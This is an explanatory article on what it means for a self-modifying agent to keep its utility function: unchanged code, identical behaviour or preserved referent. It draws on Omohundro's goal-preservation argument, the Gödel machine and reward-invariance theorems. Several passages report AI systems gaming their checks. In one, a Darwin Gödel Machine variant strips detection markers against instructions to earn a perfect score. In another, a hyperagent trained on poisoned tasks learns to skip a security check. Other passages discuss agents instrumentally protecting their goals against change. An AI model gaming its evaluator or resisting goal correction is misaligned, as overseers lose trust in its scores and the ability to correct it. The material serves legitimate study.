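# What counts as preserving a utility function: unchanged code, identical behaviour or preserved referent

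## Utility functions, self-modification and the argument that goals preserve themselves

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or course of events. Decision theorists and AI researchers use one to describe an agent's goal. The agent acts to maximise the number's expected value. Most of the theory treats the function as fixed, but an agent that runs on a computer may be able to edit its own program, including its utility function. Researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) have asked whether such an agent would keep the goal its designers gave it, and some have proved theorems implying that it would. The meaning of such a theorem depends on which of at least three senses of "keep" it uses. Keeping a goal could mean that the program text, or the mathematical function it computes, stays the same; that the agent behaves as before; or that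 the function still refers to the same things in the world after the agent's model of the world has changed.

### The agent, its beliefs and its utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model in a general form. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes next. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

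One example is a heating controller whose task is to keep a room at 20 degrees Celsius. Its actions are to run the heater for the next minute or to leave it off. Its percepts are thermometer readings, and its history is the log of every action and percept since installation. Its policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. Its belief, or world model, written ρ, gives the probability of each possible next percept, given any history and action.

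The goal comes in through a reward function, which scores each single step. Suppose the controller's score is minus the number of degrees between the room and 20, so that a perfect minute scores 0 and a minute at 17 or at 23 scores −3. The utility of a whole course of events is the discounted sum of the scores,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later scores count. (Everitt and colleagues call the step-by-step scorer a utility function too, and let it depend on the whole history.)

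Since the controller cannot know what will happen, it works with expected utility, the average over possible futures, weighted by ρ. The expected utility of following policy π after history *h* is the expected score of the next step plus γ times the expected utility of everything after it:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

Here *h′* is the history one step longer. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility after any history. Suppose that over the next minute the room will stay at 20 with probability 0.9 and rise to 21 with probability 0.1 if the heater is on, and is equally likely to stay at 20 or fall to 19 if it is off. The expected scores are −0.1 with the heater on and −0.5 with it off, so the controller, looking only one minute ahead, runs the heater. In the full sum, the same reward function scores every future step.

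### Self-modification and building a successor

A self-modification is an action that changes the agent's own later policy, utility function or code. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. In both cases, a different policy chooses the next action. Ordinary learning does not count. A controller that learns how fast the room loses heat on windy days will act differently next winter, but it is applying the same policy, a rule from histories to actions, to a longer history.

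An agent may also build or appoint a second agent to act for it. At the moment of choice, this is the same problem as self-modification, because the first agent must decide now which program will act later, and the expected-utility calculation has no term for whose hardware the program runs on. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same logical difficulty in both settings. An agent that must vouch in general for a second agent's judgements is in the same position as a machine that must establish, before it rewrites its source code, that it will still reason correctly afterwards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise groups trust in one's future self with the construction of another agent under "robust delegation", though with a difference. An agent that builds a separate agent must deal more directly with the problem of giving it the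 right values, whereas an agent that edits itself can at least leave its existing values in place. "Successor" can refer to the later agent in both cases.

### Omohundro's argument

The reason most often given for expecting an agent to keep its goal goes back to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. One is a drive to protect the utility function. The argument runs as follows.

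1. An agent ranks its options, including options that would change itself, by the utility function it has when it chooses.
2. How well the future scores by that function depends partly on what the agent's later self or successor does.
3. A successor with the same utility function will, as a rule, bring about a future that scores higher by it than a successor with a different one.
4. Therefore the agent will, as a rule, act so that its successors have the same utility function.

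The agent does not need to value keeping its goal for its own sake, because keeping the goal is a means to achieving it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The altered agent would fail at its original goal and then work against it, so the unaltered agent has strong reason to refuse.

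The most direct objection to the argument is to its first premise. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), an agent that drops a goal on Monday and does nothing to achieve it on Tuesday never violates that requirement, because by Tuesday it no longer has the goal. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a short defence of the paper, accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and denies only that abandoning it is irrational.

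In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic described Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that she makes a mistake if she doesn't press it, because she still has the goal at that point and is passing up a necessary means to it. The critic is right about expected-utility agents of the kind defined above, nearly by definition. Such an agent scores every future step with one function, so an unpainted wall on the second day lowers the value of leaving the button alone on the first. The paper's objection does limit the broader claim that every rational agent would keep its goals. A co-author replied that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, but that this is an extra assumption. Everitt and colleagues, who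 turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem, make that assumption explicitly.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds another gap, in the related argument that agents will preserve themselves. Something that helps with one of an agent's goals may set back its goals taken together, so nobody can infer what the agent will do without knowing its goals and their relative weights. For the same reason, the third premise of the goal-preservation argument has to be about the complete utility function, which already includes the weight of every aim. An agent may well give up one aim to save the rest. Omohundro (2013) allows for this in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where he writes that a defeated military system would rather accept changes that keep some of its original goals than face destruction.

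He also listed exceptions in the lecture. An agent with an unusual utility function, one that refers to the function stored inside it, could score well by changing what it stores. If storage takes up a lot of resources, an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to use. In a conflict, it might deter opponents by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it too, and letting them see this desire. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a similar but more cooperative case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier to deal with.

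### What the argument leaves undefined

The third premise and the conclusion both contain the words "the same utility function", but Omohundro never gives a test for sameness in the lecture, and his examples imply different tests. In the 2013 version he expects systems to store their data redundantly and with error detection, which protects a stored text. Yet he also expects them to take goals that their designers left implicit in a complicated algorithm and write them out as an explicit function, which replaces the text altogether. The book-burning agent is alarming because of what it does. Omohundro states without qualification that any change to the utility function will completely change future behaviour, which is true of the book-burner but false of an agent that merely doubles all its scores.

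Omohundro also contrasts two chess robots. The first robot's utility function is the number in an internal register of games won, so it can cheat by increasing the number without winning any games. The second robot's utility function is about winning actual games, and it avoids this problem only as long as the function continues to refer to actual games.

Even the list of exceptions depends on what counts as preserving a utility function, which has not been defined. An agent that deletes an unused part of its utility function changes both the code and the function, since some inputs now get a different number. But if the agent was right that the part would never matter, it behaves as it would have without the deletion, so someone who identifies goals with behaviour would not call this an exception.

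The heating controller shows how far the readings can come apart. Suppose it undergoes three changes, each starting from the original version.

In the first, an engineer (or the controller itself) rewrites the program in another language, and every temperature gets the same score as before. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) represents a program, which is a finite string, as a natural number *p*, and writes φ*ₚ* for the function that program computes. The rewrite changes *p* but not φ*ₚ*. Designers would usually want to permit such changes, and Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about modifications that save computation time while the agent behaves essentially as before.

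In the second case, someone changes a setting so that each degree of error subtracts two points instead of one. The expected utility of every policy doubles, but the ranking of policies stays the same, so the controller runs the heater at exactly the same moments.

The third change is to the world model. The old model described the room by a single number, the temperature that the wall thermometer would show. The new model describes about 10²⁷ air molecules and calculates "temperature" from their average kinetic energy. The utility function's code is unchanged and still takes an input called "temperature". In still, well-mixed air, the old and new quantities agree. When warm air collects under the ceiling, the average over the whole room is higher than the thermometer reading, so the controller switches the heater off earlier than before.

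The first two changes preserve the controller's utility function if that means keeping the same behaviour or the same referent (the thing in the world that "temperature" is about), but not if it means keeping the same code. The third change keeps the code but alters the behaviour, at the latest when the warm air gathers. It keeps the referent only if "temperature" was always about the warmth of the air and never about the reading on the wall.

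Judging by code and judging by behaviour lead to opposite conclusions in all three cases. Someone who takes the utility function to be the mathematical function rather than the program text will agree with the behaviour test on the first change and with the code test on the other two. Preserving the referent is a weak condition on its own, because a controller with a new target of 25 degrees still has a utility function about the temperature of the room.

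### Why a proof has to choose

In everyday use, the ambiguity can be settled case by case, but a proof needs a definition fixed in advance. An agent that can modify itself once can do so again, so a theorem about its goals has to cover a chain of successors of any length. The usual method is mathematical induction. One chooses a property, called the invariant, and shows that the first version has it and that whenever one version has it, the next does too. It follows that every version in the chain has the property. Everitt and colleagues use this method with an exact invariant, which is that each later policy chooses actions that score as well by the first utility function as the original policy's choices would.

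The inference works only if each step ends with the same property that the next step assumes. If that property is "has the same goal" and the phrase is left undefined, nobody can check the step, and the phrase can mean something different at each one. The controller can go badly wrong in this way.

Version 1 has the original scores and a heater that cannot bring the room above 30 degrees. Version 2 is a translation into another programming language and computes the same function. To save storage, version 3 drops the code for temperatures above 60 and returns 0 for them. The room cannot get that hot with this heater, so version 3 behaves just as version 2 did. Version 4 keeps the code of version 3's utility function unchanged and adds software to run a large furnace.

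A score of 0 is the best there is. Holding the room near 20 costs version 4, say, an average of 0.3 points a minute in small errors, and with a discount factor of 0.9999 those errors add up to −3,000 over the endless future. Heating the room by one degree a minute, from 20 past 60, costs at most 820 points, and after that every minute scores 0. Version 4 therefore heats the room past 60 degrees and keeps it there. (With a discount factor of 0.99 the small errors would come to only −30, and it would stay at 20.)

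Each new version of the controller kept "the same goal" in some defensible sense. Version 2 kept the same function, version 3 the same behaviour, and version 4 the same code. A proof that required identical code along the whole chain would have failed at version 2, and one that required the same function would have failed at version 3. One that required identical behaviour, counting only the histories the controller can actually reach, would have failed at version 4. Requiring the same referent would not have caught any of the changes, since all four utility functions are about the temperature of the room.

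## Unchanged code and unchanged function

"The utility code is unchanged" can mean that the program text is the same as before (code identity) or that the program still returns the same number for every input (function identity). Either can hold without the other. The same text can compute a different function if the machine that runs it changes, or if other code it calls changes.

Suppose the heating controller stores each thermometer reading as a whole number of tenths of a degree, so that 20.5 degrees is 205. Its utility code divides the reading by 10, finds the distance from 20 and puts a minus sign in front. A programmer speeds this up by replacing the arithmetic with a table that lists the score for each possible reading. Every score stays the same, so function identity holds even though code identity fails.

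Unchanged code can compute a different function if the interpreter, the program that carries out the code's instructions, changes. In version 2 of the programming language Python, 205 divided by 10 is 20, because dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction. In version 3 it is 20.5. The same utility code therefore gives a room at 20.5 degrees a perfect score of 0 under the old interpreter and −0.5 under the new one. Everitt and colleagues build this dependence into their model of self-modification. An agent in the model picks its next policy by name, most naturally a program text, and a separate function, ι, acts as the interpreter that assigns a policy to each name. If ι is replaced with another interpreter, the same name can stand for a different policy.

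A changed subroutine has a similar effect. Suppose the utility code calls a separate routine to fetch the temperature, and an update makes that routine return the average of the last ten readings. The text of the utility function is the same, but its scores after a sudden cold draught are different. Whether the function itself has changed has no definite answer until someone specifies its input. It is the same function if the input is the temperature the routine returns, since 19 degrees still scores −1, but a different one if the input is the thermometer's record.

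### What a checker can establish

A program can compare two texts by reading them side by side until it finds a difference, and nobody has to understand either one. Comparing two functions can also be easy if there are few possible inputs. A thermometer that delivers a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible readings, and a checker can run both programs on all of them. But if utility depends on the whole history, an hour of such readings, taken once a minute, can take about 10²⁸⁹ forms. When there are too many cases to test, the checker needs a proof that the two functions always agree.

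No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it computes the controller's original utility function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of the function a program computes, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

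A program that could always check whether two utility programs compute the same function would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Given any program M, we can write a new utility program that runs M for one step per minute of the history it is scoring, then returns the original score if M is still running, or the original score minus 1 if M has stopped. The new program always returns a score. It computes the original function if M never stops and a different function if M ever does, even if that takes nine million steps. A checker that could always tell which function the new program computes could therefore tell whether M ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every M.

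Preservation can still be proved in particular cases. An agent that wants to keep its function can restrict itself to programs it can analyse, for example by accepting a new version only with a proof that the function is preserved, or by building new versions only out of steps known to preserve it, such as replacing *x* + *x* with 2*x*. It will then reject some harmless rewrites because it has no proof that they are harmless. Schmidhuber (2003) accepts a similar limitation in *Gödel Machines*, where a self-improving program ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. He thinks that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because it concerns infinite sets of inputs and a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

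### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility code. It may make a change only after proving that the change raises expected utility, as measured by its current utility function.

The contents of the machine's storage at a given moment are a string of bits, *s*, and the state of its surroundings is *Env*. Part of *s* is the software. At the start, the software consists of a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm and need not be a good one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. A typical utility function is the expected total of the rewards still to come:

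$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *t* is the current time step, *T* is the end of the machine's life, *r*(τ) is the reward it receives at step τ, and μ is a probability distribution, possibly unknown, over the environment's reactions. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the initial software and *u*, and also include standard mathematics.

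The searcher tests "proof techniques", which are programs that write out proofs. Each technique *w* has a starting probability P(*w*), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase *i* the searcher runs every technique with P(*w*) of at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱP(*w*) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two steps in phase 4 and about a million in phase 23. A technique can extend its proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record what some part of storage contains, so it cannot add an invalid step.

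A technique may also write out a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" of this form:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

*Switchbit* is a single bit of storage. The left side is the utility of setting it to 1 at time *t*₁, so that *switchprog* takes over, and the right side is the utility of leaving it at 0. (The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit replaced".) When an instruction called *check* recognises such a theorem, it confirms that enough time remains before *t*₁, sets the bit to 1, waits for *t*₁ to pass and hands control to *switchprog*. The initial software has no other way to rewrite itself.

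This rule is strict because leaving the bit at 0 means continuing the search, so the value on the right includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. If a rewrite available now has a utility of 100 and another hour of searching would find one with a utility of 120, even after accounting for the delay, the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem therefore states that any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

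The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install, whatever the two utilities are. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its practical value also depends on their being true. If consistent axioms misdescribe the heater, the machine can use them to construct a valid proof in favour of a rewrite that leaves the room cold.

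### What the Gödel machine holds fixed

The design lets *switchprog* overwrite everything in storage except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, or spend ten years of a hundred-year life building a faster computer. In an environment where the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever, it may delete the proof searcher. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise classes the searcher as part of the machine's changeable state. The machine may also change the utility function and the target theorem, but only if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones.

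The design does hold fixed the standard of judgement at the moment of switching. The *u* in the target theorem is the utility function that the machine's axioms contain at that moment, and it appears on both sides of the inequality, so the machine cannot pass the test by changing the standard. Suppose a proposed rewrite makes the controller's utility code return 0, the best possible score, for every reading. The rewritten controller would have no reason to run the heater, and the room would fall to, say, 10 degrees. By the present code, that loses 10 points a minute, so the searcher will find no target theorem for this rewrite, as long as the machine's axioms are true.

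After a machine switches to a new utility function, it judges the next switch by the new function. Only the forecast it made before switching then protects the original function. Schmidhuber argues that this is enough, because a proof that the first rewrite is useful must already account for all the later rewrites it makes possible.

The controller that dropped its scores above 60 degrees and later gained a furnace tests that argument. A Gödel machine would have to prove that dropping the scores has better consequences by the original function. Those consequences include any furnace the successor would install, and every minute at 61 degrees lowers the original score by 41 points. If the axioms allow for furnaces, the proof fails unless furnaces are very unlikely. If the axioms include the claim that no heater can take the room above 30 degrees, the proof can succeed, but whether the change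 is actually better by the original function then depends on whether that claim is true.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove will do no harm. Under this version the machine could double all its scores, provided that the rewriting itself did not lower *u*, because the successor would act exactly as before. The strict version would allow the doubling only if it brought some gain, such as greater speed. Neither version requires the old and new utility functions to be equal.

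An earlier algorithm, Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH, does require equality. Given a function *f* to compute, it looks for programs that provably compute *f*(*z*) for every input *z*, and spends most of its time running whichever has the best proven time limit for the current input. Schmidhuber objects that this wastes effort by proving more than necessary when only one input matters. The objection is fair for a problem solver, but for an agent that is supposed to keep its goal, the extra proof is a safeguard, because two functions that agree on every input also agree on unexpected ones, such as 61 degrees.

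### Freezing the text

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the Gödel machine, but the machine's axioms and utility function come from outside as read-only data. This returns to requiring unchanged code, at least for the utility function, and there are good reasons to want that.

Code identity is transitive. If version 1 has the same text as version 2, and version 2 the same text as version 3, then versions 1 and 3 match. Extending this by induction to a thousand successors only requires checking that each copied the file correctly. Function identity is also transitive, but each new version needs its own proof that it computes the same function as the last, and in some cases nobody will find one. Freezing the utility code also leaves the agent free to improve its world model and its planning.

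However, requiring unchanged code rules out replacing it with a lookup table, translating it into another language and even fixing an obvious bug. The requirement also protects less than it seems to, because the same text computes the same function only if the interpreter and all the subroutines stay the same. In the original Gödel machine, a hardwired state-transition rule acts as the interpreter. The hardware axioms describe that rule, so a proof about a program is a proof about what it will do on that hardware. A designer could freeze the subroutines and the interpreter along with the utility code, but the rest of the agent probably uses them too, and they are among the parts most worth upgrading.

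Even if the code and everything it runs on, down to the chip, stay unchanged, somebody can still corrupt the inputs, and the word "temperature" can come to refer to something else. Some safety proofs nevertheless assume that the reward function stays exactly the same. This is reasonable if the proof's other assumptions cover what the code doesn't fix, such as its inputs and what its terms refer to.

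### Tests in place of proofs

Researchers who have built systems on the model of the Gödel machine have mostly dropped its requirement of proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that for most changes to a real AI system, nobody can prove a net benefit. An extra testing tool, for example, may help one coding agent and confuse another. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent modifies its own code, and the system tests the result on benchmark tasks. Every variant that compiles and can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Variants with higher scores are more likely to be chosen to modify themselves next, but every variant has some chance. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.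 The score fell twice on the line of descent to the best agent.

This procedure does not establish that any single rewrite is an improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that an agent with a high score may have poor descendants. They therefore rate an agent by the pooled success rate of that agent and all its descendants so far. They prove that perfect knowledge of a related quantity, the expected performance of the best agent in an agent's line, would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof needs strong assumptions: only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. The original Gödel machine has only one life and must use some of its time to search for proofs, so the result applies to laboratory development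 of coding agents and not to an agent operating in the world.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, bring back an explicit rule for accepting a rewrite. Their system compares each candidate with the current version on fresh samples, and adopts it only if a statistical test shows an improvement. The tests share an error budget δ. One schedule gives the *k*-th test a permitted error rate of δ/[*k*(*k*+1)]. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second gets about 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests are run. If the individual tests are valid, the probability that the system ever adopts a change that doesn't improve it is at most δ. In one simulated task, 76.5% of runs that relied on a quick screening instead of this rule adopted at least one such change.

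Wu and colleagues are also unusually clear about what has to stay the same. They define utility as an average score,

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}\left[r(s, Z)\right]$$

where *r* is the scoring rule and *P* is the distribution from which the test cases *Z* come. The result that utility never falls (with probability at least 1 − δ) requires the same *U* throughout. That is a form of function identity, and it covers more than the scoring code, since the same rule applied to a different mix of test cases gives a different *U*. The guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's in another way. It compares two versions as they stand, and leaves out the effect of a change on the rest of the search.

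*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds a condition for learning from test results. The set of candidates the agent chooses from must stay bounded relative to the amount of validation data; otherwise, a better score on that data is not enough. Hiding the test is one way to make scores harder to exploit. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The same paper cites a 78.3% success rate for a recent self-improving agent on 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench.

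All these systems keep the standard of judgement outside the part that the agent can edit, whereas the original Gödel machine may rewrite its standard but has to justify the change. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how an agent can get around a protected scorer. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the underlying language model from writing out imaginary tool calls and results. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool, and a hidden function looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call. After two modifications, one variant reached a perfect score by removing the markers, against instructions, so that the function had nothing to detect. The scoring code had not changed and still computed the same function of the log, but a perfect score no longer meant that the problem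 was solved.

Later work lets the agent edit more, but still not the evaluator that scores it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. In simulated peer review, the system's agreement with real accept-or-reject decisions rose from 0% to 71%, though the initial 0% was partly due to answers in the wrong format. The agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data or the underlying model, partly to prevent it from gaming the evaluation. But a fixed evaluator can still reward bad behaviour if its tasks are flawed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in a hyperagent's benchmark that rewarded skipping a security check on web connections. The agent wrote a standing instruction to skip the check,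 and its successors kept producing insecure code even after further development on a clean benchmark.

If the agent could also revise the evaluation, such systems would be closer to Schmidhuber's design, but they would lack the proof that the new standard is better when judged by the old one. Pu and colleagues warn that a higher score may then reflect only a change in what the score measures.

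## Identical behaviour under a different utility function

An agent's utility function affects the rest of the world through what the agent does. On a behavioural definition, an agent keeps its goal if its old and new versions are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they choose the same actions, even if its code or its scores change. Whether they count as equivalent can depend on which situations are compared, because an agent meets only a few of the situations it could have met.

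The differences are easy to calculate in a small decision problem where an agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a middle point, where one more step gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes right.

### Grades of equivalence

The weakest equivalence requires the same actions only on the histories that the agents reach. Suppose the left-hand path led to a room with two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. If someone swapped these two rewards in the agent's reward function, the agent would press the wrong button there. But it would still go right and never enter the room, so nobody watching could tell that anything had changed.

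A stricter requirement is that the old and new utility functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment. This rules out the swapped buttons, because an optimal policy must also choose optimally on histories the agent never reaches. It also means that the two agents take the same actions on the histories they do reach, if they break ties in the same way.

A stricter test requires both utility functions to have the same optimal policies in every environment of some class, such as all versions of the left-right problem in which the right-hand path fails up to 10% of the time. Enlarging the class makes the test stricter.

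Another way to strengthen the test of identical behaviour is to compare the whole ranking of policies instead of only the top. Two utility functions that rank all policies alike in an environment have the same optimal policies there, but two with the same optimal policies may rank the rest differently. If the agent had a third option, going straight on, which paid 1.2 and ended the task, the original agent would rank right (1.8) first, straight on (1.2) second and left (1) last. If left paid 1.5 instead, right would still come first, but left would rank above straight on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such pairs of reward functions exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. The lower part of the ranking matters when an agent can't find the best policy and has to use another.

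Two versions of an agent can rank the options in one environment identically without sharing the same optimal policies across a class of environments, and the reverse is also possible. In the three-way problem, going right is worth at least 1.62 in every environment where it fails no more than 10% of the time. Both versions of the agent therefore go right in all of these environments, although they rank the other two options differently.

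Skalse and Abate illustrate the opposite case with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward results and −1 for each leftward one. Another gives −1 for going exactly right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so they rank all policies the same way. On a grid where every move goes exactly as intended, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

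Two functions that rank all policies alike in every environment of a class also have the same optimal policies throughout it.

### Rescaling and shaping

Some changes to a utility function never affect an agent's choices. If an agent ranks lotteries (outcomes with probabilities attached) by the expected value of *u*, replacing *u* with 5*u* + 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies every expected value by 5 and then adds 100. The same is true of any positive multiplier and any added constant. Such a change is called a positive affine transformation, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other change preserves all preferences between lotteries.

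To see why, suppose the worst outcome scores 0, the best scores 10 and a third scores 4. The agent is then indifferent between getting the third outcome for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. If a new function gives the worst outcome 100 and the best 150, it must give the third 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120 to keep the agent indifferent. By the same reasoning, every outcome's new score must be 5 times its old score plus 100. Squaring the scores keeps the order of the outcomes but changes the agent's attitude to gambles. The original agent prefers a certain 4 to a 30% chance of 10, which is worth 3. After squaring, the certain outcome is worth 16 and the gamble is worth 30, so the agent takes the gamble.

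This result is about the utility of a whole course of events. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change the agent's behaviour if the task never ends, since every course of events then gains the same total. But the left-right problem does end, and if we subtract 1 from every step, left is worth 0 and right is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The agent now goes left, because the right-hand path has one more step to subtract from.

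Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied a less obvious change in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with 0 for states where the task ends. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add to its reward

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains a state's potential on entering the state and loses it again on leaving, and the factor γ makes the two amounts cancel exactly after discounting. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. (If the task never ends, this holds as long as the potentials are bounded.)

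In the left-right problem, let Φ be 5 at the middle point and 0 elsewhere. The reward for the first step to the right becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for the last step becomes 2 − 5 = −3. Going right is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8 and going left is still worth 1, even though two of the three rewards have changed.

Designers use shaping because rewards for progress help an agent find the goal sooner, but bonuses that don't follow the formula can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the rewards had been based on a potential that rose towards the goal, riding away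 would have cancelled the reward for approaching.

The 1999 result that shaping is harmless had an earlier version, which the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace to Porteus (1975). Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

### Which changes are harmless in a known environment

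If the environment is known, many more changes are harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes preserve optimal policies, preferences between lotteries and several other things. They left open which changes preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate solved that problem in 2023, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). These results apply to environments with finitely many states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

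| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward function that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Preferences between all lotteries over courses of events | Positive scaling and shaping |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment | Positive scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Actions in the states that an optimal agent visits | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in those states |

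Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same, as on the slippery grid. It also includes any change to the reward for a result with probability zero.

Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for preserving the optimal policies. There must be some function ψ from states to numbers such that, for every state *s* and action *a*,

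$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when *a* was optimal under the old rewards. *R*₂ is the new reward function, and ψ gives the new value of each state. One can therefore choose any values for the states and then set the rewards so that the old optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short. In the left-right problem, left can pay anything below 1.8, including minus a million.

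If only the visited states count, the rewards elsewhere can take almost any value, as long as they don't make leaving the usual path attractive. If pressing a button in the room on the left gave a reward of 100, the reward for going left would have to fall far enough to keep the agent away.

### How equivalence ends

Suppose again that the altered agent's utility function values left at 1.5 instead of 1, and that left and right are the only options. Right is still worth 1.8, so both agents go right. Then the right-hand path develops a fault, and one time in five the last step gives no reward. Going right is now worth 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. The original agent still goes right, because 1.44 is more than 1, but the altered agent goes left.

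The agent with the shaped rewards still matches the original. Its last step now gives a reward of −3 four times in five and −5 otherwise, an average of −3.4, so going right is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 3.4 = 1.44.

Checking the full ranking of policies before the fault would not have exposed the altered agent. With only two options, it ranked every policy as the original did, even policies that choose at random. Raising the reward for left from 1 to 1.5 is a combination of changes that the table lists as harmless to the ranking. Multiplying every reward by 0.375, then shaping with potentials of −1.125 at the start and −1.25 at the middle point, makes the reward for left 1.5 and leaves the rewards for both steps on the right at their original values. It also makes the reward for a failed last step 1.25, which a final change reduces to 0. This reduction counts as redistribution because a failed last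 step had probability zero, and it stops being harmless when the step can fail.

Behavioural equivalence therefore holds relative to a set of environments. It also depends on the agents' beliefs, since an agent calculates with the probabilities in its world model, not the true ones. If both agents believe that the right-hand path never fails, they will both go right even after the fault appears. As they learn about the fault, the altered agent switches to left when it puts the chance of failure above 1 in 6, while the original agent switches only above 4 in 9. They act differently when their estimates fall between those figures, so a few failed trips could end an equivalence that had lasted for years.

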